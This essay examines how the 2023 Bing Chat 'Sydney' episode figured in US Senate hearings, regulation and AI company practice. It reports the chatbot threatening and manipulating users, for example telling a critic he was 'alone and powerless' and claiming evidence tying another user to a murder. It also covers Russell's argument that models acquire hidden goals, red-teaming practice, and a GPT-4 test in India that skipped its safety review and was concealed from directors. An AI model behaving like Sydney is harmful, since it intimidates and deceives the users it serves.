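Sydney came up in the US Senate at least twice in 2023. In July, the computer scientist Stuart Russell cited Roose's conversation with Sydney as a sign that language models may acquire goals nobody gave them. In September, Senator Josh Hawley held up Roose's article in front of Microsoft's president and asked him to keep children off Bing Chat. But no regulator is known to have opened a case, ordered a recall or written a rule because of what the chatbot said, and governments gave other reasons for that year's main AI measures.

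### Russell's "marry me" goal

Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, testified on 25 July 2023 before the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. The other witnesses were Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. All three had signed the extinction statement.

Russell (2023) uses Sydney in an argument in the document he submitted beforehand, *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*. Training teaches a language model to imitate how people choose words, and people usually choose them for a purpose, such as winning an argument, keeping a job or persuading someone to marry them. Russell thought a model might pick up these purposes too, much as a model trained on several languages learns a separate mode for each. Something in a conversation could then activate one of the purposes, and the model would start choosing words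 that served it.

Russell used Roose's transcript as his example. Something Roose typed seemed to have activated what Russell called the "marry me" goal, and the chatbot kept returning to it no matter how often Roose changed the subject.

Russell worried more about large-scale persuasion than about marriages. A model with many goals acquired from people need not be consistent, so it might persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax. If hundreds of millions of people used such a model every day, it could shift public opinion without anyone intending it to. His example was slowly growing hostility toward China that made nuclear war more likely "for no good reason". He also thought developers had no way to find out which goals a model had acquired, and no obvious way to fix the problem while they kept training models to imitate people.

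The transcript supports this only in part. The chatbot did return to love four times after Roose had asked for something else, which looks like the pursuit of a goal. But Russell listed garden rakes among the subjects that failed to distract it, although Roose's question about rakes did distract it for one reply. Sydney also called Roose's Valentine's dinner boring, and a system choosing its words to win him over should have noticed that this wasn't helping. A model with no goal, continuing the pattern of its own earlier replies, would behave just as Sydney did.

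Russell wrote only that models "may be" forming goals. His case for regulation depends only on the weaker claim that nobody could tell whether Sydney had a goal, which was true in 2023.

### Would his rules have caught Bing Chat?

Russell wanted AI companies to prove that their systems were safe before selling them, as makers of aircraft and medicines must. Food safety experts had told him that there were far more regulations for sandwiches than for AI. He also asked for a new federal agency, because Congress could not pass laws fast enough to keep up. The table compares his more specific proposals with what Bing Chat did in February.

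| Russell's proposal | Would it have applied to Bing Chat? |
|---|---|
| Licenses for companies and registration of their systems | Yes, but the effect would depend on what the agency tested |
| A right to know whether one is talking to a person or a machine | Yes, but users already knew |
| A ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people | No |
| A shutdown mechanism that the company must use if a system copies itself or breaks into other computers | No; the chatbot claimed to have used developers' webcams, but almost certainly couldn't |
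| Removal from the market for unacceptable behavior, such as defaming real people or helping to make biological weapons | Possibly, because it told O'Brien it had evidence tying him to a murder |

None of these proposals would have prohibited the chatbot from telling Roose that it loved him. The rule on defamation fits O'Brien's conversation much better, although the chatbot made the accusation only to O'Brien, and defamation normally requires telling someone else. Russell didn't mention O'Brien's case and instead illustrated the rule with ChatGPT, which had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and an Australian mayor of bribery.

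Russell expected the proposal for forced removal to change how companies develop their systems. He told the senators that a company might go out of business if it had to keep a product off the market until it could show that the misbehavior would never happen again, so it would have a strong reason to understand its systems, or to redesign them until it did. Microsoft's limit of five chat turns, which Russell called a "panicked response", would not have met that standard, because shortening conversations did not explain what had gone wrong.

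### What nobody said aloud

When he spoke, Russell made the same argument without repeating the example that supported it. He told the subcommittee that language models "probably absorb all-too-human goals". No senator or witness says "Bing", "Sydney" or "Roose" in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official record of the July hearing.

When the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, quoted from the written testimony, he chose a different story, about the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Blumenthal said the word he kept hearing from the public about AI was "scary". He connected their fears to a demonstration at an earlier hearing, in which software had imitated his voice, and to science fiction about machines out of control.

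Sydney could naturally have come up at least twice that afternoon. In one exchange, Hawley asked Amodei whether Anthropic planned to build its model into Google's search engine, and suggested this would be frightening. He didn't mention that Microsoft had built GPT-4 into Bing five months earlier. He was worried about Google's power to hold people's attention and sell them things, so a chatbot that insulted its users may not have seemed relevant.

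Blumenthal later pointed out that AI companies, unlike airlines, had no duty to report failures. A company could discover an "Oh, my God, how did that happen?" incident, he said, and never disclose it. All three witnesses supported a reporting requirement, and Russell added that forced recalls would depend on one. Nobody mentioned the complaint from India, which would have been a good example because it came more than two months before the launch and no agency existed to receive a report.

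Amodei made much the same point as Kevin Scott had in February, that it was hard to detect everything an AI system might do wrong "without first broadly deploying it to users, which is what creates the risk". Unlike Scott, he took this as a reason for the government to fund better tests.

The same subcommittee had held its first AI hearing on 16 May, with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Gary Marcus and Christina Montgomery of IBM. None of the opening statements in the Senate Judiciary Committee's record mentions Sydney. Marcus, who had named Bing as a worry around the time of the pause letter, opened with examples from other chatbots. One had falsely accused a law professor, another seemed to have played a role in a suicide, and a third had advised a user who claimed to be 13 on how to hide from her parents a trip with a 31-year-old man. He also complained that OpenAI was caught up in a competition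 between search engines that had pushed Google's parent company to "rush out products". That race had also alarmed Hinton, who likewise did not cite Sydney's threats or declarations of love.

Altman told the senators that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it. He did not mention that people had been talking to an early version through Bing for the last five weeks of that testing period.

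### Hawley and Microsoft's president

Congress discussed Sydney at greatest length on 12 September, when Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, appeared before the subcommittee. Hawley began by asking about children's privacy. According to Miller's *Transcript* (2023), he established that children could use Bing Chat from about the age of 13, and doubted that Microsoft could verify their ages. Smith described the company's safeguards, saying that if somebody asked how to commit suicide, a classifier would recognize the question and the system would encourage the person to get help.

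In the second round of questions, Hawley asked Smith to commit to a higher age limit. Smith answered that South Korea's education minister wanted digital textbooks with AI tutors, and that a chatbot could help an eighth grader with algebra. Hawley then turned to Roose's article. According to *Senate Hearing 118-154*, he said that Microsoft's chatbot had urged a man to break up his marriage, and asked whether 13-year-olds should be having such conversations. Smith replied, "I actually don't want Bing Chat to break up anybody's marriage."

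Smith defended Microsoft by saying that only 20,000 people had access at the time, and that Roose had spent two hours on Valentine's evening "ignoring his wife" and trying to break the system. He said Microsoft had fixed the problem the next day, and that if Roose tried again, "it will not happen".

Some of this doesn't hold up well:

- Microsoft introduced its limits on 17 February. That was the day after Roose's article appeared, but three days after the conversation.
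- Roose had told the chatbot that he and his wife had just had a lovely dinner together.
- The figure of 20,000 makes the episode look worse. In March, Microsoft had called the strange conversations a handful of examples from a preview with a million testers. Five such conversations among a million people would be one in 200,000, but five among 20,000 would be one in 4,000.
- Copilot's reply to Colin Fraser, five months after the hearing, came in a conversation very close to the case that Smith had used to show how the safeguards worked.

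Hawley and Smith drew opposite lessons from the episode. Smith thought it showed that Microsoft could learn from real users and fix a fault within "hours and days", which he said set AI apart from social media. Hawley replied that learning from real users meant having some failures first, and that he didn't want any child to be Microsoft's "guinea pig". Both thought the chatbot had malfunctioned, but they disagreed about who should bear the risk while the company worked out what was wrong. Neither suggested that the chatbot had goals of its own or that its successors might endanger humanity.

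Axios (2023) reported that Smith declined to commit to raising the age limit. He supported licenses for the most advanced models, which Blumenthal and Hawley had just proposed in a plan for AI legislation. When Hawley asked why parents should trust Microsoft with their children, Smith said he wasn't asking for trust, which was why licenses should be required. Hawley pointed out that no such requirement existed yet. Blumenthal hoped for a law by the end of the year, but Congress did not pass one.

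### What regulators and governments acted on

Regulators could have acted against Bing Chat under existing law, as Italy's data protection authority did against two other chatbots. On 2 February 2023, five days before Bing Chat's launch, the authority ordered the company behind Replika, a chatbot sold as a virtual friend, to stop using Italians' data. It cited risks to children and emotionally fragile people. At the end of March it temporarily blocked ChatGPT, citing a data leak, the lack of a legal basis for collecting so much personal information, and the absence of age checks. Its concerns about Replika would also have applied fairly well to Bing Chat, which told a married man he didn't love his wife, but Bing Chat was open only to testers at the time.

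The closest thing to a case about Bing Chat was the European Commission's 2024 demand for internal documents about Bing's AI features, made under the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission was concerned about false answers, deepfakes and voter manipulation. It did not give the Sydney episode, by then more than a year old, as a reason.

The broader measures of 2023 were mostly about what AI systems could do or what people could do with them. On 21 July, seven companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments at the White House to test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. President Biden's executive order of 30 October began by listing risks such as fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs and threats to national security. It required companies to report safety tests of their most powerful models, which it initially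 defined by the amount of computing used in training, not by how they treated users.

Two days later, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI safety. It came closer to addressing the Sydney episode than the other measures did, because it referred to unintended problems of control and of "alignment with human intent". But it listed cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as the areas of particular concern, and it named no chatbot.

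The European Union was already working on its AI Act. Russell told the senators that the EU had been forced to add a new section for large language models, because nobody had foreseen them when the drafting began. The EU's member governments had already put rules for general-purpose AI into their version of the law on 6 December 2022, two months before Bing Chat launched. The European Parliament wrote stricter rules in the spring of 2023, when ChatGPT was the obvious reason to hurry. Russell also wanted people to have the right to know when they are talking to a machine, which was already in the European Commission's first draft of April 2021.

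### An example or a cause?

Russell used Sydney as a memorable example, but he would almost certainly have asked for much the same rules without it. He had been working on how to keep control of powerful AI for about ten years, and he took his proposal for a mandatory shutdown mechanism from guidelines that another organization had published in 2018.

Hawley is a slightly better candidate, since an age limit is at least a plausible response to what Roose described. But in July he had named children as one of his four priorities for AI legislation, and he compared AI companies to social media companies throughout. In September he asked about Bing's age limit before he mentioned Roose. He brought up the article only after Smith started talking about algebra, which suggests Hawley was looking for a good reply.

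A rule that fits Sydney and little else would be better evidence that the episode caused government action, for instance a requirement that companies test chatbots in long, emotional conversations or withdraw one that threatens its users. A bill that gained such a clause in the weeks after 16 February 2023, before GPT-4 and the pause letter became other possible explanations, would also help. Memos in which legislative staff discussed the transcript while choosing what to regulate would be stronger still, as would testimony from someone who opposed regulation until they read the transcript.

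A speech can also influence policy long after the hearing and leave little trace. Senators who heard Hawley's questions may have remembered the chatbot and the marriage when they later voted on something else. A researcher would need to ask them to show this, preferably without mentioning Sydney first.

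## What had Microsoft and OpenAI been told, and did AI companies change course?

Brad Smith told senators that Microsoft had learned about Sydney's behavior from real users and fixed it within days. But other users had complained about similar behavior more than two months before the launch. OpenAI had also reportedly advised Microsoft to slow down. In 2022, Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on the public in India, reportedly without the safety review the two companies had agreed on.

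The public learned of the missing review only in 2024, and it became part of a dispute over honesty and procedure at OpenAI. The chatbot's insults hardly mattered in that dispute. AI companies made some changes after February 2023, but there is little evidence that the Sydney episode led any of them to release models more slowly.

### The complaints from India

On 23 November 2022, a user called Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot "became rude" after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. Gupta warned that its behavior might be reported. According to *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023), the chatbot answered that nobody would listen to Gupta or believe the story, and added, "You are alone and powerless." When Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, it called the idea "a futile and desperate attempt".

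Other people added their own experiences to the thread. On 5 December, one user described an argument over who ran Twitter, which Elon Musk had bought in October. According to Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago*, the chatbot insisted that Parag Agrawal was still chief executive and accused the user of spreading disinformation. The exchange closely resembles the later argument about *Avatar*.

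A third user wrote that the bot should be "removed or fixed completely". The customer service representative who handled the thread didn't recognize the product and asked whether this was a Bing issue. The posts went largely unnoticed until 20 February 2023, when Ben Schmidt, who worked at the data-mapping company Nomic, found them and wrote about them on Mastodon. He thought Microsoft had tested Sydney in Indonesia as well. Gary Marcus, who publicized the thread the next day, first took it for a hoax because he found it hard to believe that Microsoft had known in November and "powered through".

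Neither Fortune nor Futurism could verify the transcripts. The best reason to believe them is that they date from November 2022, so nobody could have written them to imitate the famous screenshots of February 2023.

That same month, Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive who later described the retrained chat styles, had written that Sydney had run in several markets for a year "with no one complaining", and that the number of such complaints was "literally zero". According to Semafor, he conceded afterward that his team seemed to have overlooked a few.

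Parakhin may well have believed what he wrote, since a handful of forum posts is easy to miss and the representative who read them didn't know what they were about. But that means Microsoft was running a public test without a reliable way for complaints to reach the people running it. Semafor's reporter excused executives for not reading the forum but faulted them for failing to expect trouble. Microsoft had already withdrawn Tay, and Meta had recently taken down a chatbot trained on scientific papers that produced, among other things, a fake study on the benefits of eating crushed glass.

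Microsoft said the tests in India used "earlier models" and had helped it prepare the new Bing. It remains unclear which model insulted Gupta. If it was an older one, changing the model hadn't removed the problem, and Microsoft should have looked for a cause elsewhere in the product or its training. If it was GPT-4, which OpenAI had shared with Microsoft that summer, Microsoft's users had already seen roughly the same model fail in a similar way.

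### OpenAI's advice to slow down

In early 2023, OpenAI warned Microsoft about putting its technology into Bing too quickly, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*. The Journal's unnamed sources said OpenAI's team had pointed out the risk of releasing a chatbot based on an unfinished version of GPT-4 without training it more. OpenAI expected it would take time to reduce "inaccurate or bizarre responses". Microsoft launched the chatbot anyway, and users received many responses of both kinds.

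The warning was accurate, but both companies had commercial reasons for wanting the other to wait. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November, while Microsoft was still working on Bing, and had given Microsoft only a few weeks' notice. Microsoft employees worried that ChatGPT would draw attention away from Bing, and some executives had misgivings about the timing. In early 2023 Microsoft was about to release a rival to ChatGPT that ran on a stronger model, and OpenAI thought it was too soon. The two companies' salespeople sometimes pitched the same customers.

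None of this makes the advice wrong, and OpenAI knew its own model better than anyone. But a warning about "bizarre responses" is a warning about quality. OpenAI is not reported to have predicted that the chatbot would threaten people, or to have said that releasing it would be dangerous. Microsoft could have read the warning as an ordinary argument about whether a product was ready.

In a document for the British government, Microsoft (2023) wrote that it and OpenAI had carried out extensive *red teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. It said other testers had "extensively probed" Bing Chat for problems that could arise in normal use. This makes the failure more puzzling, because an argument about a film's release date is normal use. The testers may have kept their conversations short, or they may have seen hostile replies and not thought them serious enough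 to delay the launch. Microsoft hasn't published the test results that would settle this.

In the New York Times that month, AI ethics consultant Reid Blackman called it "a hopeless strategy at scale" to expect companies like Microsoft to follow very expensive practices that no law requires.

### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI did have a procedure for deciding whether a new model was ready. They had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose processes, Microsoft told the British government, dated from 2021. In Microsoft's description, a review works like this:

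1. The two companies agree on thresholds of capability. A model that crosses one needs a review before its first release or before a company builds it into a product.
2. Teams write up how they looked for risks, measured them and reduced them. This can include red teaming and tests by outsiders.
3. The joint board considers these documents, and the review also covers what the model is able to do.
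4. Microsoft separately reviews the finished product, to check whether the safeguards it has added work.

Giving users in India access to GPT-4 should have triggered such a review, since Microsoft lists GPT-4 among the models that went through the process. It is much less certain that a review would have prevented the threats. The joint board's part of the process focuses on the model and its abilities, while Bing Chat's hostility depended partly on the system prompt and search results, which Microsoft added afterward. Microsoft's own product review was better suited to catching that hostility.

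Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, said that a predecessor to the safety board had reviewed and approved the early 2023 release. If so, the February version of Bing Chat passed its review and still told O'Brien that he was like Hitler. Skipping the review in India broke the companies' own rules, but it can't have been the main reason for what happened in February.

Shaw's mention of a "predecessor" seems to conflict with Microsoft's statement that the joint board's processes dated from 2021. Both can be true if the procedure existed before the board took its final form. But Microsoft could then argue that the board technically had no authority over a test in 2022.

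### How the release in India became known

The public first heard about the missing review in June 2024, when The New York Times reported an account from Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI and quit that April. According to Kokotajlo, some OpenAI employees believed that the version of Bing Microsoft had tested in India in 2022 contained GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft didn't get the safety board's approval before the test. He said the board learned of the test through a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely toward users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

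If Kokotajlo was right about those reports, the evidence against Parakhin's "literally zero" goes beyond a few forum posts. Because the safety board belonged to both companies, news of the strange behavior should have reached somebody at Microsoft before the launch, even if it didn't reach Parakhin.

Shaw denied the whole story. He said the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023. Kokotajlo's version was secondhand, so readers at the time had little reason to believe it over Shaw's. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* said anyone hoping for "jaw-dropping allegations" would be disappointed, because this was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article and Microsoft denied it.

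Microsoft later reversed itself and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) dates the confirmation to April 2026, after an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in The New Yorker. It may have come earlier, since accounts from the spring of 2025 already treat the GPT-4 test as fact. As reported, Microsoft confirmed only the use of GPT-4, not Kokotajlo's claims about what the safety board knew or did.

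In March 2025, the Wall Street Journal published an excerpt from a book about OpenAI by its reporter Keach Hagey. Her account, summarized in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, added the accusation that Altman had not told OpenAI's directors about the India test. The New Yorker then reported that one director, Tasha McCauley, learned of it when an employee took her aside as she was leaving a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had just spent hours briefing the directors without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the breach "was kind of completely ignored".

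Hilton's remark supports Kokotajlo's account, but the two aren't entirely independent witnesses, since both signed the open letter that Kokotajlo's group published in June 2024. The McCauley story is better corroboration because it involves a specific conversation with someone in a position to be told.

The accounts still disagree about who was responsible. Madhyamam, summarizing The New Yorker, reports that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Zvi Mowshowitz states in *OpenAI #12* that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch the test. If Microsoft acted against OpenAI's advice, Altman's fault was keeping quiet about another company's breach, which is bad but different from approving it.

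Mowshowitz also thinks the India test may have permanently affected later AI systems, because its results ended up in their training data. The Sydney character did get into later models, but probably through the enormous coverage in February 2023 rather than a forum thread that hardly anyone had read before then.

### Two other disputes about safety reviews

The India test is easy to confuse with two other complaints about Altman, because all three involve GPT-4 and the joint safety board. In the table, "directors" means the members of OpenAI's own board, who could dismiss Altman, not the members of the joint safety board, which reviewed models.

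| Subject | When | The complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Bing test in India | 2022 | Microsoft used GPT-4 without the joint board's approval, and Altman didn't tell the directors |
| Three additions to GPT-4 | Winter 2022 | Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved all three, but the director Helen Toner found that it had approved only one |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2023 | Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that according to OpenAI's lawyers the model didn't need a joint review, but the head lawyer denied having said so |

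Only the India test involved Sydney. GPT-4 Turbo was a later version of the model, and the argument about it was over what Altman had said about the lawyers' advice. Mowshowitz thought skipping the GPT-4 Turbo review was "not crazy" in itself, but misrepresenting the lawyers was unacceptable.

GPT-4 Turbo came up in court on 7 May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman and OpenAI of abandoning the company's charitable mission. According to Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer asked David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, to suppose that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer answered that a board could not accept this even if the model turned out to be safe.

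Schizer's principle would also apply to India. Getting lucky doesn't excuse a company for skipping a review, because the model may be more dangerous next time. But he was answering a hypothetical question and had no firsthand knowledge of either event.

Two witnesses who had been at OpenAI appeared the same day. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on a team preparing for *artificial general intelligence* (AGI, meaning AI that can do anything a person can), said that the company had become less focused on research and more focused on products. She left after hearing at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve her team. In a recorded deposition, McCauley said the directors had "buckets of concerns" about Altman, including that he lied and resisted oversight. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said.

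The trial didn't settle whether OpenAI had been careless about safety. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported that the judge had told the lawyers it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". The jury sided with Altman and OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

### Did the India test cost Altman his job?

OpenAI's directors removed Altman in November 2023, saying he "was not consistently candid" with them, and took him back within days. Many people assumed that fear of dangerous AI was behind the removal. Ilya Sutskever, a director and the company's chief scientist, encouraged that idea the next day by telling staff that the removal was necessary to make sure AGI would benefit all of humanity. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reported that Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, then told employees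 the decision had nothing to do with OpenAI's "safety or security/privacy practices". But Lightcap was speaking for management and hadn't taken part in the vote.

The later accounts mostly support the directors' stated reason. Mowshowitz's summary of Hagey's article has nine points, including India. The others include Altman's failure to tell the directors that ChatGPT was coming, his personal ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and a claim that he had tried to push Toner off the board by attributing an invented remark to McCauley. Mowshowitz considered that last claim alone enough to justify firing Altman. Sutskever had also gathered some seventy pages of Slack messages as evidence, according to thezvi in *OpenAI #16*.

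The directors had so much other material that they would very probably have acted as they did even without the India test. The test may have mattered more as an early sign that they couldn't rely on Altman for news about safety. They had a similar complaint about ChatGPT. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without any communication to the board, according to the Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Nobody thought ChatGPT had threatened its users, so the board was plainly objecting to not being told.

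Still, candor and safety are harder to separate here than Mowshowitz suggests. He thinks Altman's allies spread a false story that the firing was about AI safety. That seems right if it means the directors weren't reacting to a frightening model. But all three disputes in the table were about whether somebody had followed a safety procedure, and the directors could hardly supervise safety at OpenAI if they didn't know what its partner had released. A director could care about the India breach entirely because of the danger of future models, but complain only that Altman had concealed it.

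WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the events, found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", as quoted in *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors*. The New Yorker's reporting casts some doubt on how extensive the review was, describing an inquiry that focused on narrow questions of possible criminality and never produced a published report.

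Sydney's threats had almost nothing to do with Microsoft releasing the chatbot in India without approval or Altman not telling the directors. Both would have happened even if the chatbot had been polite. Its rudeness mattered mainly because, according to Kokotajlo, that was how the safety board found out about the release.

### The weeks after Roose's article

If Sydney made AI companies more cautious, we would expect them to have delayed releases, tested models for longer or cited Bing Chat when explaining a new policy. The weeks after 16 February 2023 are the best place to look for delays, because the companies had several releases coming.

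Mollman wrote at the time that OpenAI and Microsoft were hurrying to reassure the public. OpenAI published two long posts that month. The first, on 16 February, explained how the company shaped ChatGPT's behavior and promised users more say over it. It dealt largely with complaints that ChatGPT was politically biased. Roose's article appeared the same day, so it is unlikely to have prompted the post, though the earlier screenshots may have affected the timing. The second post, on 24 February, set out OpenAI's plans for AGI. Altman wrote in it that OpenAI was becoming more cautious as its systems grew more capable, but he defended releasing them gradually so that people could adapt and the company could learn from their use. Microsoft defended Bing Chat in roughly the same way.

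Microsoft limited conversation length and, within a week of Roose's article, brought the chatbot to its mobile apps and Skype. In early May it opened Bing Chat to anyone with a Microsoft account. Yusuf Mehdi had told Axios in February, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab", as quoted in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*. He said Microsoft had to release the product and test it with people. On this view, public testing was meant to reveal behavior like Sydney's, so the episode was no reason to stop.

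OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. The six months of testing that Altman later described to senators began long before anyone outside the companies had heard of Sydney, so the testing can't have been a response, though the last weeks of training might have been. GeekWire noted on the day of the release that the Bing version sometimes got into disputes with users and the ChatGPT version mostly didn't. OpenAI would have had good reason to use the February conversations as examples of what to avoid, but it hasn't said it did.

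Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March. It capped the number of exchanges in a conversation, saying this would help keep conversations useful and on topic. This is the most likely case of another company learning from Sydney, because Microsoft had introduced the same unusual restriction a month earlier for much the same reason. But Google didn't attribute the cap to Bing, and such limits also reduce computing costs. Bard's release also shows how little the episode slowed the competition. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organization, called that competition "toxic" in the institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety*, and worried that companies were releasing products before anyone fully understood their behavior.

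In a March 2023 statement of its views on safety, Anthropic explained that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but held it back for safety research. It said it was now releasing Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Bing Chat may have contributed to that decision as one of the products that narrowed the gap, in which case Microsoft's launch made a cautious company more willing to release its model.

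### Changes that lasted

By October 2023, Microsoft's safety practices showed a few signs of Bing Chat's influence. The company's submission to the British government lists limits on the number of exchanges per session "to limit conversational drift". It also says that red teams working on Bing Chat look for harmful replies to well-meaning users, as well as ways attackers could misuse the system. The session limits clearly come from the events of February, although Microsoft doesn't mention Sydney. The testing for harm to well-meaning users is weaker evidence of influence, since Microsoft says it had testers doing this before the launch.

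Other changes in the same document came after Sydney but have no clear link to it. Microsoft was preparing to have outside experts test powerful new models before release, which it attributed to the commitments it had made at the White House in July. It was also extending its own red teaming to every generative AI product it considered high-risk. Sydney may have helped persuade people inside the company that this work was worth paying for, but it would take internal documents to show that.

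OpenAI eventually shortened its testing, which would disappoint anyone who hoped Sydney had taught the industry to wait. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* cites a 2025 Financial Times report that the company was giving some evaluators only days to test its most powerful models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One tester called the change "reckless" and said that this was when the company should be more careful, though better tools could make a short test more useful than a long one used to be.

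Several people who left OpenAI complained that it had kept the attitude behind the Bing launch. William Saunders, a research engineer who resigned in February 2024, said he hadn't signed up to "put things out into the world and see what happens". Kokotajlo had told Altman in 2023 that OpenAI should "pivot to safety" and devote more of its effort to guarding against risks. He said that Altman claimed to agree but that little changed. Kokotajlo would have been hard to satisfy, since he put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%. But he cited the India test as an example of a safety procedure that failed to slow anything down, and he is one of the few insiders known to have drawn a lesson about company policy from Sydney's early history.

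Researchers at AI companies have been more willing than executives to name Sydney. Anthropic's 2025 announcement of its work on persona vectors opened with the chatbot's declarations of love and threats of blackmail, as a familiar case of a model's character changing unexpectedly. The announcement also cited Grok's "MechaHitler" episode, and the mention of Sydney doesn't prove that it inspired the research. But the researchers were working on a problem that Sydney had made famous, and they expected their readers to remember it.
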